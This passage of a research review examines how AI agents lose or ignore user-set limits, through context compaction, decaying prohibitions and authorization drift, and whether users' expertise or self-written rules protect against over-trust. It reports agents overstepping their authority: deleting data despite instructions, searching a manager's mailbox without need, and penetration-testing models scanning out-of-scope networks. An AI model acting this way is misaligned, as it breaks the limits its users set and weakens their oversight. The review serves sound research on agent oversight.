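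The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was stored. Compaction did not increase violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the software preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the user had given the rule in the conversation, and by 45 when the rule was a memory entry that the software compacted with everything else. These rates are probably higher than a typical product's because Chen required very short summaries. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15.

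As of December 2026, none of these experiments covers the strongest models available. GPT-5.4 is nine months old, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex are slightly older, and gpt-oss-120b came out sixteen months ago. The newest models may write better summaries, and larger context windows postpone compaction, but even a better model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the more recent models that Ying and colleagues tested, overstepped in 62% of runs without the limits and in none with them.

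The loss is also preventable. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy lasting instructions from the user's messages into a separate list, which the software attached to each new summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, and agents with the list chose the compliant action in at least 93% of test questions.

### Instructions that are still in view

Agents sometimes break instructions even when they have them in view. In the inbox experiment, 13 of 100 sessions ended in deletions even though the agent had just reread the condition. Ying and colleagues found the same problem in the six tasks of their first experiment, where agents overstepped in 28 of 300 runs (9%) with the limits in view and a forbidden action available. In the ten later tasks the figure was zero, so compliance seems to depend heavily on the task.

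An instruction can also lose effect when it is far from the request it applies to. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b an instruction at the start of a 100,000-token history and later made a request to which it applied. The model's behavior matched the instruction in 73% of clear cases, compared with 28% when it had no instruction and nearly 100% when the instruction came immediately before the request. On a related test with two answers to choose from, two smaller models did barely better with an early instruction than with none, even though the instruction was still in their context window.

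Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found a decline in compliance with instructions in conversations of no more than about 35,000 tokens, long before most software would compact them. Early in a simulated session of fixing a faulty web application, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to include something, such as an incident number, and five told it to avoid something, such as bullet points. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long incident report, which a program checked against the rules.

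Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with separate results for each rule showed the same pattern. The third, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. Compliance declined as the amount of text in the context grew, and the number of turns had no clear effect.

If safeguards behave the same way, users will get misleading feedback. A required phrase at the top of every reply suggests that the model is still following the policy file, when it may already have stopped following the prohibitions, which make up most safeguards. But Gamage tested only formatting rules, and bullet points are a natural format for an incident report. Models may follow a rule against deleting files more reliably. The experiment also dates from March and April 2026 and included models as old as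 GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Instruction files in real projects

Putting an instruction in a file that the software reloads avoids most of the loss from compaction, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will follow the instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents follow such instructions in public code repositories. The researchers matched files such as CLAUDE.md with the commits (saved changes to the code) that agents made while each version of the file was in force. A model wrote a small program to check each instruction, and the researchers ran each program on the commits to which its instruction applied.

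Of the 2,053 instructions that could be checked, agents followed 54% in every relevant commit, 37% in none, and only 8% in some but not all. Average compliance was 60% overall, 66% for Copilot, 52% for Claude Code and 51% for Codex.

The average is imprecise because half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so their result could only be 0% or 100%. The split persisted when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five commits. A bigger problem is that only 67 of the 94 checking programs they inspected by hand worked correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they are. Other programs passed a commit by default when they found nothing to check, which makes agents look more compliant than they are.

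The all-or-nothing pattern somewhat supports the view that experienced users delegate sensibly. If an agent tends either to follow an instruction consistently or to ignore it, a user can find most of the ignored instructions by looking at a few commits. A user who does this and then worries less about the instructions the agent followed is relying on good evidence.

It is weaker evidence about safeguards, because most of the instructions concerned the code itself, testing, or documentation. Only 18 were about security, with an average compliance of 59%. Voria and colleagues also had to leave out any instruction whose effect does not show in the files, such as "run the linter", a tool that checks code for errors. "Ask me before you delete anything" has the same problem, because a user can't tell from the files alone whether the agent asked. Checking the files afterwards therefore works for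 coding conventions but not for many of the limits that matter most.

### Overreach that no instruction mentions

An agent can also follow a written instruction and still overstep in a way the user did not think to mention. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 tasks for *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. In each task, the agent had a permitted route that was sufficient but laborious, and a tempting shortcut outside its authority. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background when the contact record it already had was enough. Most of the limits were ordinary professional norms that the prompt did not state.

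Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of its runs, usually by collecting more data than it needed. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, while the Llama models, which completed far fewer, overstepped in less than 18%. For most tasks, at least one run by some model succeeded without overstepping, so overstepping was generally unnecessary.

These rates are much higher than a user should expect, because the researchers kept a task only if trial agents had taken one of its shortcuts in at least two of eight runs. The comparison between models is more informative. Models that performed better also overreached more, so a user who sees an agent become more competent has no reason to conclude that it has also become more restrained. A written instruction about deletion would not have prevented any of the mailbox searches.

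### Scope limits in penetration testing

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The permission covers only certain networks, and testing any others may be illegal, so testers have a strong reason to state the limits clearly. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes people who gave language models explicit limits of this kind and still saw the models exceed them.

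One participant asked a model to test the connection to two authorized parts of a network. The model discovered a third, outside the agreed scope, and tested that as well without further instruction. In another case, the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible line of attack, and the participant selected it. The model later recognized that the network was not on the original list but continued, on the grounds that the participant had approved it.

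Compaction can't explain the second case, because the model still had the original limit. It had two conflicting signals from the same person and acted on the more recent, more permissive one. The participant shares responsibility, since reading the suggestion carefully would have revealed the problem. But a user who has already set a scope may well assume that the agent will offer only options within it, and so read each option less carefully. When a model identified out-of-scope targets for a third participant, the participant explicitly forbade them and the tests did not go ahead, but this worked only because the participant was reading the proposals.

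### What a clean trial can show

Many users rely on a trial of their own. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If an instruction fails in a proportion *p* of runs, independently each time, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

*(1 – p)ⁿ.*

If an agent fails in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent runs is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. After 30 runs without a failure, lower failure rates that would still be unacceptable for many purposes remain quite possible.

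| Failure rate per run | Chance of 30 clean runs | Expected failures in the next 250 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25 |
| 5% | 21% | 12.5 |
| 2% | 55% | 5 |
| 1% | 74% | 2.5 |

The best estimate of the failure rate is lower than the 10%. After 30 clean runs, a user who began with no idea of the rate, and thought every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, should expect a failure in about one run in 32. A user who already had good reason to think that agents usually comply could estimate a lower rate. A clean trial therefore justifies more trust than the user had before, but a rate of one in 32 would still mean about eight failures in the next 250 runs.

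Some violations are also easy to miss. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that an agent can go well outside its authority without doing any harm, and that a test that checks only for harm will score this as safe. A user who counts a run as clean because nothing went missing makes the same mistake. The agent may have read private files or skipped a question it should have asked in several of those 30 runs.

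More importantly, conditions can change after the trial, as they did for Yue. Suppose that one in 50 of a user's runs is long enough to compact, and that 30% of those end in a violation, as in the inbox experiment. The overall failure rate is 0.6%, and the user has an 83% chance of seeing 30 clean runs. There is a 55% chance that none of the 30 compacts, in which case the user learns nothing about what happens when one does. If the user then moves the agent to a much larger inbox, every run may compact, which would raise the failure rate from 0.6% to 30% even though the agent and the instruction are the same.

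A trial can also show no violations because the agent had no chance to commit any. In one part of their first experiment, Ying and colleagues removed the limits from the summary but gave the agent no way to carry out the forbidden action. They saw no violations in 300 runs, which alone would suggest a failure rate of about 1% at most. When they made the action available, 55% of runs had violations. A test inbox with nothing tempting to delete has the same weakness. To learn anything about long runs, a user would need to let the agent continue past a compaction, on a copy of the data that includes something tempting to delete.

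Without such a trial, published measurements give a rough starting estimate. In real sessions, a compaction removed 37% of the limits on what an agent should leave alone, and in two experiments agents broke about 37% of the limits they had lost. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of about 14% for a run in which the context is compacted once and the agent has an occasion to overstep. If the summaries are as good as those of Claude Opus 4.6, which omitted about 17% of the rules it was given, the estimate falls to 6%. Both estimates combine results from different models and tasks, and neither includes cases in which an agent breaks an instruction it still has.

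Even the lower estimate is high enough to affect how closely a user should watch the agent. For the developer whose time costs $120 an hour, spending ten minutes checking a run's deletions costs $20. If the check has an even chance of preventing the harm, then at a failure rate of 6% it pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $670. Relying on the instruction alone may be reasonable for a mailbox with a working trash folder, but it is much harder to justify for a production database.

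## Does expertise protect against over-trust?

Weak instructions would matter less if expert users noticed when an instruction failed. Domain skill might help a user recognize a wrong action, and long experience with agents or professional knowledge of how AI fails might help them know which mistakes to look for. Any of the three might also make a user overconfident. Most of the relevant studies test how well people with different kinds of expertise catch an automated system's mistakes. That question is related but easier to study, and it doesn't involve safeguards that users wrote themselves.

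### Pilots and radiologists

Trained pilots make the same kinds of errors with automation that Skitka found in students. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated airliners fly scenarios where they could make omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation against other information more often and made fewer errors. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signs that had never appeared.

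Parasuraman and Manzey's finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that experts become complacent too leaves open how much expertise helps.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to give the product a good record. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

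| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so nobody could have told from those results which group was best at catching mistakes. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Moderate experience made little difference. These accuracy rates would not carry over to a real clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions and 30% of the last 40 were wrong.

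Other medical research mostly points the same way. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors do, and that people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to check. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes the literature as inconclusive on whether inexperience consistently contributes to automation bias.

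### Domain skill in work with agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each had six tasks to complete with an agent. In two of the six, the work had a defect that was easy to miss. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that had a recorded result. Those who rated themselves more proficient in Python oversaw the agent more effectively.

Domain experts also seem to work with agents differently from novices. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they analyzed data with an agent's help. The experts broke plans into parts, steered the agent and questioned its output, while the novices pasted in what it gave them. Expertise affected whether the finished work was valid and whether the person could defend it more than whether it looked complete. A novice could therefore produce an analysis that looked as good as an expert's without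 knowing it was wrong.

In all these studies, people were checking the kind of work they knew how to do. But a safeguard often concerns what the agent does while it works. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily, about both kinds of checking (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The developers rated how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

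Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. If the rate among the other developers is 67%, the confidence interval allows for a rate among careful reviewers of about 45% to 74%, so careful reviewers could still be moderately less likely to approve actions without close review.

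Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what the agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of risky action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check, but it may also be that cautious people both read diffs and look closely at commands. The researchers tested 76 combinations of review practice and action type, and only six were significant. In one of those six, developers who consulted documentation approved the reading of secrets without close review more often.

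### Do technical professionals notice less?

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that expertise can worsen over-trust. In the study, 303 people each worked with an AI agent on three tasks from a set of nine that included ranking job applicants, booking travel and assessing code. The researchers had secretly tampered with the agent so that something was wrong in every task. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

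Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. IT professionals noticed problems less often than the others with all three.

| Warning | IT professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" but give no significance test. With three tasks per person, the percentages for the weakest warning fit 14 of 207 tasks for the professionals and 33 of 342 for everyone else. If the two groups were equally good at noticing problems, a gap at least this large would turn up about 24% of the time. Combining all three warnings lowers this to about 17%, still well within sampling noise. Both calculations treat each person's three tasks as independent. They probably aren't, so the gap may be even less meaningful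 than these figures suggest.

The same numbers are still evidence against the idea that technical professionals are much better at this. Under the weakest warning, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7.5 percentage points worse than the other participants to about 1.7 points better. Any benefit from an IT background was therefore probably small, though the study doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at this.

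The comparison is also a poor test of domain skill, because IT professionals have no special knowledge of most of the tasks. For the two coding tasks, Li and colleagues report that the professionals noticed 0% and 9.1% of the problems, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for the others. These percentages are consistent with groups of 22 professionals and 37 others. If so, each gap reflects only a handful of people.

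The difference was clearer when participants were compared by formal education. Those with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that general competence offers little protection, although a degree is not the same as skill at the task.

Li and colleagues explain the paradox by proposing that experts judge the agent's output but take for granted how the agent produced it. The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation, since many developers who scrutinized code did not scrutinize actions. But no one has shown that experts do worse, so there is not yet a need to explain why they would.

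### Long experience with agents

People who have used agents for longer tend to give them more freedom. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers found that those with more AI experience would accept more autonomy from it. In Anthropic's usage data, more experienced users also tend to use auto-approve more, though they interrupt the agent more often too.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers made up for the extra freedom by reviewing risky actions more closely or adding other safeguards. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how the developers handled the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review. None of their 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards such as restricted access was significant.

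This is a problem for the view that experienced users delegate sensibly, and so is another of their results. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. If developers mainly adjusted autonomy to the stakes, the kind of work should matter more. However, 70% of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may come from developers making sensible distinctions of their own. More developers also give agents high autonomy in testing (53%) than in security and compliance (39%), which is a reasonable order. Wu and colleagues note that many products apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, which would make it harder to vary autonomy by kind of work.

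Unlike the evidence above, two of the experiments directly measured whether experienced users catch more mistakes, and neither found that they did. In *Looks Fine to Me*, experience with agentic tools had no significant relationship with fixing defects. But with only 36 participants, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Li and colleagues found that frequent users of AI noticed problems in 8.0% of tasks and less frequent users in 10.3%, also not a significant difference. Nearly everyone in that sample used AI at least occasionally, and participants were asked how often they used it, not how long they had been using it.

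Experience might help more if it came with better feedback. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied skilled players working with an AI in a question-answering competition, where players soon find out whether an answer was right. Their trust improved by 10% between the first round and the seventh, and the gap between their trust and the AI's performance was 8% among strong players and 22% among weak ones. People who approve shell commands can do so for a year without learning which approvals were mistakes, because they may never find out that a command read a file it shouldn't have.

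### Knowing how AI fails

Yue's expertise was mostly of this kind, and one result from the survey by Wu and colleagues seems relevant to it. Almost three quarters of the developers surveyed knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Of these developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns.

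Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, and for how they were recruited. The odds of often approving actions without close review were still 2.76 times as high among developers who knew of an incident. With a baseline rate of 43%, that corresponds to a rate of about 68%. The estimate is rough (confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), partly because only 46 developers reported no incidents or concerns.

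The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot establish whether learning about failures makes people careless. The effect could run the other way, since a developer who approves commands without reading them will probably see more of them go wrong. People who tick more boxes in one part of a survey may also do so in another, although removing the 12 respondents who gave the same answer for every action type did not change the result.

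Two other findings from the survey count against the idea that knowing the risks protects people. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. More than 60% of all respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and excessive permissions, but greater concern was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any of 80 comparisons. It was associated with some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from prompts.

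All of these figures are developers' self-reports. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones. They did not ask about allowlists, the standing rules that let certain actions run without a prompt. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit, not an error, so the survey shows how widespread light review is but not how much of it is misplaced.

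Having heard of an incident is also very different from having professional knowledge of how AI fails, and none of these studies compared alignment researchers or security specialists with other users. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) provides some related evidence. An AI literacy workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but students' ratings of their own knowledge of generative AI predicted neither their behavior nor their performance. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses can therefore change what they do, but how much they say they know is a poor predictor of how careful they will be.

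### Bad experiences and sceptical habits

People who have had trouble with AI themselves may be more alert than people who have only heard about it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who had, or thought they might have had, a bad experience with AI noticed problems in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for other participants. That gap is larger than the one between IT professionals and everyone else, and much less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.011). It also agrees with the training experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which seeing failures worked better than hearing a warning.

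People with bad experiences trusted AI less than other participants and said they double-checked it more, but they still missed more than 90% of the problems. They were also nearly as confident as the others that they could spot its mistakes, at 3.96 compared with 4.11 on a five-point scale.

Li and colleagues also credit a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. Participants who said they relied on their own judgment noticed 19.6% of problems, compared with 14.1% for all participants. Those who had little trust in the agent's correctness during the tasks noticed 23.2%, while those with more trust noticed 7.0%. The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because noticing a problem is a good reason to lose trust. Catching a mistake may also have made people more likely to say they relied on their own judgment.

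Attitudes measured before the tasks avoid this difficulty, but the results are mixed. Participants who noticed a problem had begun with slightly lower trust on average, 3.68 compared with 3.96. But when the researchers divided people by their initial trust, the two groups noticed almost the same share of problems, 8.2% and 8.3%. Dividing them by how often they said they checked AI output gave the same two percentages. Past bad experience, however, was associated with noticing more problems in both kinds of analysis.

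The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger experiment that gives better evidence that scepticism protects against over-trust. In it, 2,784 participants reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they viewed AI more favorably or if the correction took extra effort. The effort matters for agents because finding out what a command did is often harder than correcting a label.

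In the experiment by Li and colleagues, stronger warnings helped more people notice a problem, but people who saw them and still missed it often trusted the agent more afterwards. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them. A professional who knows that an agent has safeguards might draw the same conclusion, although the study did not test this.

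### Self-assured users who defer less

Some research suggests that people who consider themselves experts rely on AI too little. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) had 529 people play a game in which three diners split the bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish is the better choice in a single round, but ordering it can lead the others to do the same later. Players could consult an AI adviser before each choice. The researchers asked them beforehand how familiar they were with such games and then, after some training, tested how well they understood this one.

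Players who claimed more familiarity followed the advice less, even though they reported trusting the adviser more. Each additional standard deviation of claimed familiarity was associated with a rate of following the advice that was 0.29 standard deviations lower and reported trust that was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Someone who measured only reported trust would have wrongly expected these players to follow the advice more.

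Relying on their own judgment did not help these players. The best version of the adviser picked the better dish 78% of the time and the worst version 60%, while the players averaged 59%. People who claimed more familiarity also tended to score lower on the test of the game. Those who understood the game better kept closer track of what the other diners were doing, which led them to follow the advice slightly more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the self-assured players may have thought the advice was good but their own judgment better. They may also have been polite when rating the adviser.

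*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which found that those who overestimated their own competence rejected AI recommendations they should have accepted. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

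These findings are a good reason not to assume that confident experts over-trust every kind of AI, but they apply less well to agents. Schaffer's players had to move the mouse over the adviser to see its recommendation, so a player who felt no need for help played on without it, whereas an agent on auto-approve keeps acting unless the user stops it. Someone who is sure they would spot a mistake may ignore an adviser but feel comfortable leaving an agent to run, in which case their confidence makes them rely on the agent more.

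### Which expertise helps

Of the three kinds of expertise, domain skill has the best evidence of protecting against over-trust. It helped radiologists reject wrong suggestions and was associated with better oversight of agents among Python programmers. The benefit is limited, as the radiologists' errors show, and it depends on the user seeing the agent's relevant work. A database administrator who reads a command that deletes a table will know what it does, but that knowledge doesn't help if the command runs under auto-approve or is hidden in a familiar-looking script.

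There is little evidence that long experience with agents protects users against over-trust, although the studies that found no effect could have missed a modest one. There is even less evidence that professional knowledge of how AI fails protects them. Users who knew about incidents tended to be less careful when approving actions, and the research does not include people who study AI failures for a living, the group best placed to show a benefit. Having personally seen AI go wrong seems to help somewhat, but users can have that experience without being experts.

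Yue's knowledge of AI would have been most useful when she moved the agent to a much larger inbox, but she apparently gave more weight to the few weeks it had worked well on the toy inbox.

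## Do people watch less closely once they have set rules?

The research on expertise shows how well people catch an automated system's mistakes, but not whether setting a rule changes how closely they watch it. The most direct test of the second question is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 people, none of whom worked in the software industry.

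### Three ways to supervise a simulated day

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real accounts or money.

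One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let 8 run automatically and sent 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set four standing rules to allow, ask or never. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information, and the software enforced them. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

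People who set rules blocked 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with model review. In Yan's adjusted estimates, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gap with the approval group remained significant. All three groups allowed nearly all required actions.

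The 35 people in the rules group faced 245 cases of overreach between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 automatically and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to an approval prompt, where participants approved 133 and denied 66. Participants had explicitly approved 90% of the 148 cases that went ahead.

Many cases reached a prompt because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Sixteen of the 35 chose it for all four categories. This was often reasonable, because three of the categories contained both useful and unwanted actions, and "never" would have blocked both. In the private information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Participants had no way of knowing that when they set the rule, and 23 chose "ask" while only 10 chose "never".

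An "ask" rule protects users only if they refuse overreach when prompted. The rules group approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the approval group and 46.1% in the model-review group. The difference appeared for all seven actions.

| Overreach | Approved each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
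| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. Yet the rules group let through about 1.4 more cases of overreach per person than the approval group.

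### Why the rules group approved more

Self-selection explains part of the gap at the prompts, but not all of it. A person who set "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about their messages, so the strictest participants are missing from some rows of the table. Rules settled 46 of the 245 cases without a prompt, but even if participants would have denied all of them, the group would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, well above the approval group's 40%.

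The way Yan recruited the rules group also doesn't seem to explain the result. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Those later recruits may have differed from the rest, but the gaps were larger among participants from the randomized phase, at 25 points with the approval group and 19 with the model review group. These estimates are less precise because only 16 people in the rules group came from that phase.

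A harder problem is that the designs differed in several ways at once. The rules group also saw fewer prompts than the approval group, and a different mix. The approval group had to allow plainly useful actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, so an offer of travel insurance may have stood out. The model-review group knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so they could take each prompt as a warning. People who had chosen "ask" as a rule may instead have taken a prompt as a sign that the assistant was following their instructions. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess.

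The study also had no group without a safeguard, so the gap could mean that setting rules made people more permissive or that approving 18 actions in a row made them stricter.

It is unclear whether the rules group paid less attention. They spent 3,415 seconds on 381 prompts, or about 9.0 seconds each. The same calculation gives about 7.9 seconds for the approval group and 12.0 for model review. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts in the approval group, 52% in the rules group and 70% under model review, so the times are roughly what one would expect if people took longer over questionable actions. The participants who set rules may have read the prompts as carefully as everyone else and then approved more of them.

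The gap between the groups remains when calling the airport is excluded, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61%. Yan counted any action that the assigned task did not require as "overreach", including that call, which nearly everyone in every group was happy for the assistant to make. Someone who thinks that most users delegate sensibly could therefore also object to the word. Some of the approvals contradicted what participants had said earlier. Before the task, Yan asked everyone which actions an assistant should take automatically, ask about first or never take. Participants in the rules group later received prompts for 56 cases of overreach that they had said an assistant should never do, and approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details.

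The experiment helps assess two of the four accounts. A long record of reliability can't have caused the difference, because the assistant had no record and the whole day lasted a few minutes. The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since the rules group saw 10.9 on average and the model-review group 10. The illusion account predicts that a difference will appear in the first session, as it did here. But that account also predicts a stronger sense of control, which Yan did not find. It also concerns how people who write a rule differ from people who receive the same one, and everyone in the rules group set their own.

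The result may not apply to experts, who might realize that "ask" leaves every decision open and choose "never" more often. But many developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they often approved risky actions without close review, so there is no strong reason to expect experts to do better at the prompts. Experts also rely heavily on written instructions, which Yan did not test.

The rules worked perfectly in the simulation because Yan had assigned every action to its category in advance. A real product would have to sort unfamiliar tools by itself. Yan built software that does this with a language model, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. A user who relaxed after setting such a rule would have somewhat less protection than a "never" rule should give.

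### Operators who choose their own settings

Human factors researchers call automation adaptable when the operator decides how much of the work it does. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports an experiment that comes close to comparing people who set a rule with people who receive one. The 36 students in the analysis used a flight simulation with three tasks: steering, managing fuel, and watching an automated system that corrected faults on four gauges. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the student had to catch it.

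Half the students could press the space bar to automate the steering for ten seconds whenever they liked. Each of the others was paired with one of these students and had their steering switched at the same moments, with no control over it. Langer used the same matching for lottery tickets.

The students who controlled the switching caught 88.8% of the missed faults, compared with 81.7% for their partners. Bailey and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Their figures imply a rough 95% confidence interval from 5 points worse to 19 points better for the students in control, so having control is unlikely to have made monitoring much worse. But the students in control managed their fuel less accurately and rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61 for their partners. Bailey and colleagues suggest that deciding when to automate had become an additional task.

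That is also why the result may not carry over to agents. The students kept making decisions, which may have kept them alert, whereas a standing rule appeals to users because they can set it once and forget it. The students also controlled the steering and not the system they were monitoring, while an agent's user sets limits on the same agent they are supposed to watch.

The automation's reliability had a clearer effect than students' control over it. Students caught 79.6% of the faults the system missed when it missed 10% of all faults, and 90.9% when it missed 35%. This result supports the attention account, and it held whether or not the students had chosen when to automate the steering.

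Choosing settings doesn't necessarily help people use automation well, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it showed them more about how it worked. Letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting.

### Drivers with better brakes

There is a larger body of research on risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they have protection of any kind, whoever provided it. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed an extreme version called risk homeostasis, which he compares to a thermostat in *Accident Models: Risk Homeostasis* (2011). On this theory, people are willing to accept a certain level of risk, and if a safety measure takes them below it, they behave less carefully until they return to it. Safer equipment would then have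 no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it also changed how much risk people want to take.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of Munich taxis, described by Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving behavior in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly but not significantly higher accident rate. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl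 identified six ways drivers compensate for added safety, including driving less attentively when they feel safer.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the brakes changed how people drove. It also means the drivers neither designed nor chose the brakes. If the same process affects users of AI agents, they should relax just as much under a rule from their employer as under one they wrote themselves. So if users watch less closely after setting a rule, that would not show that writing it gave them an illusion of control.

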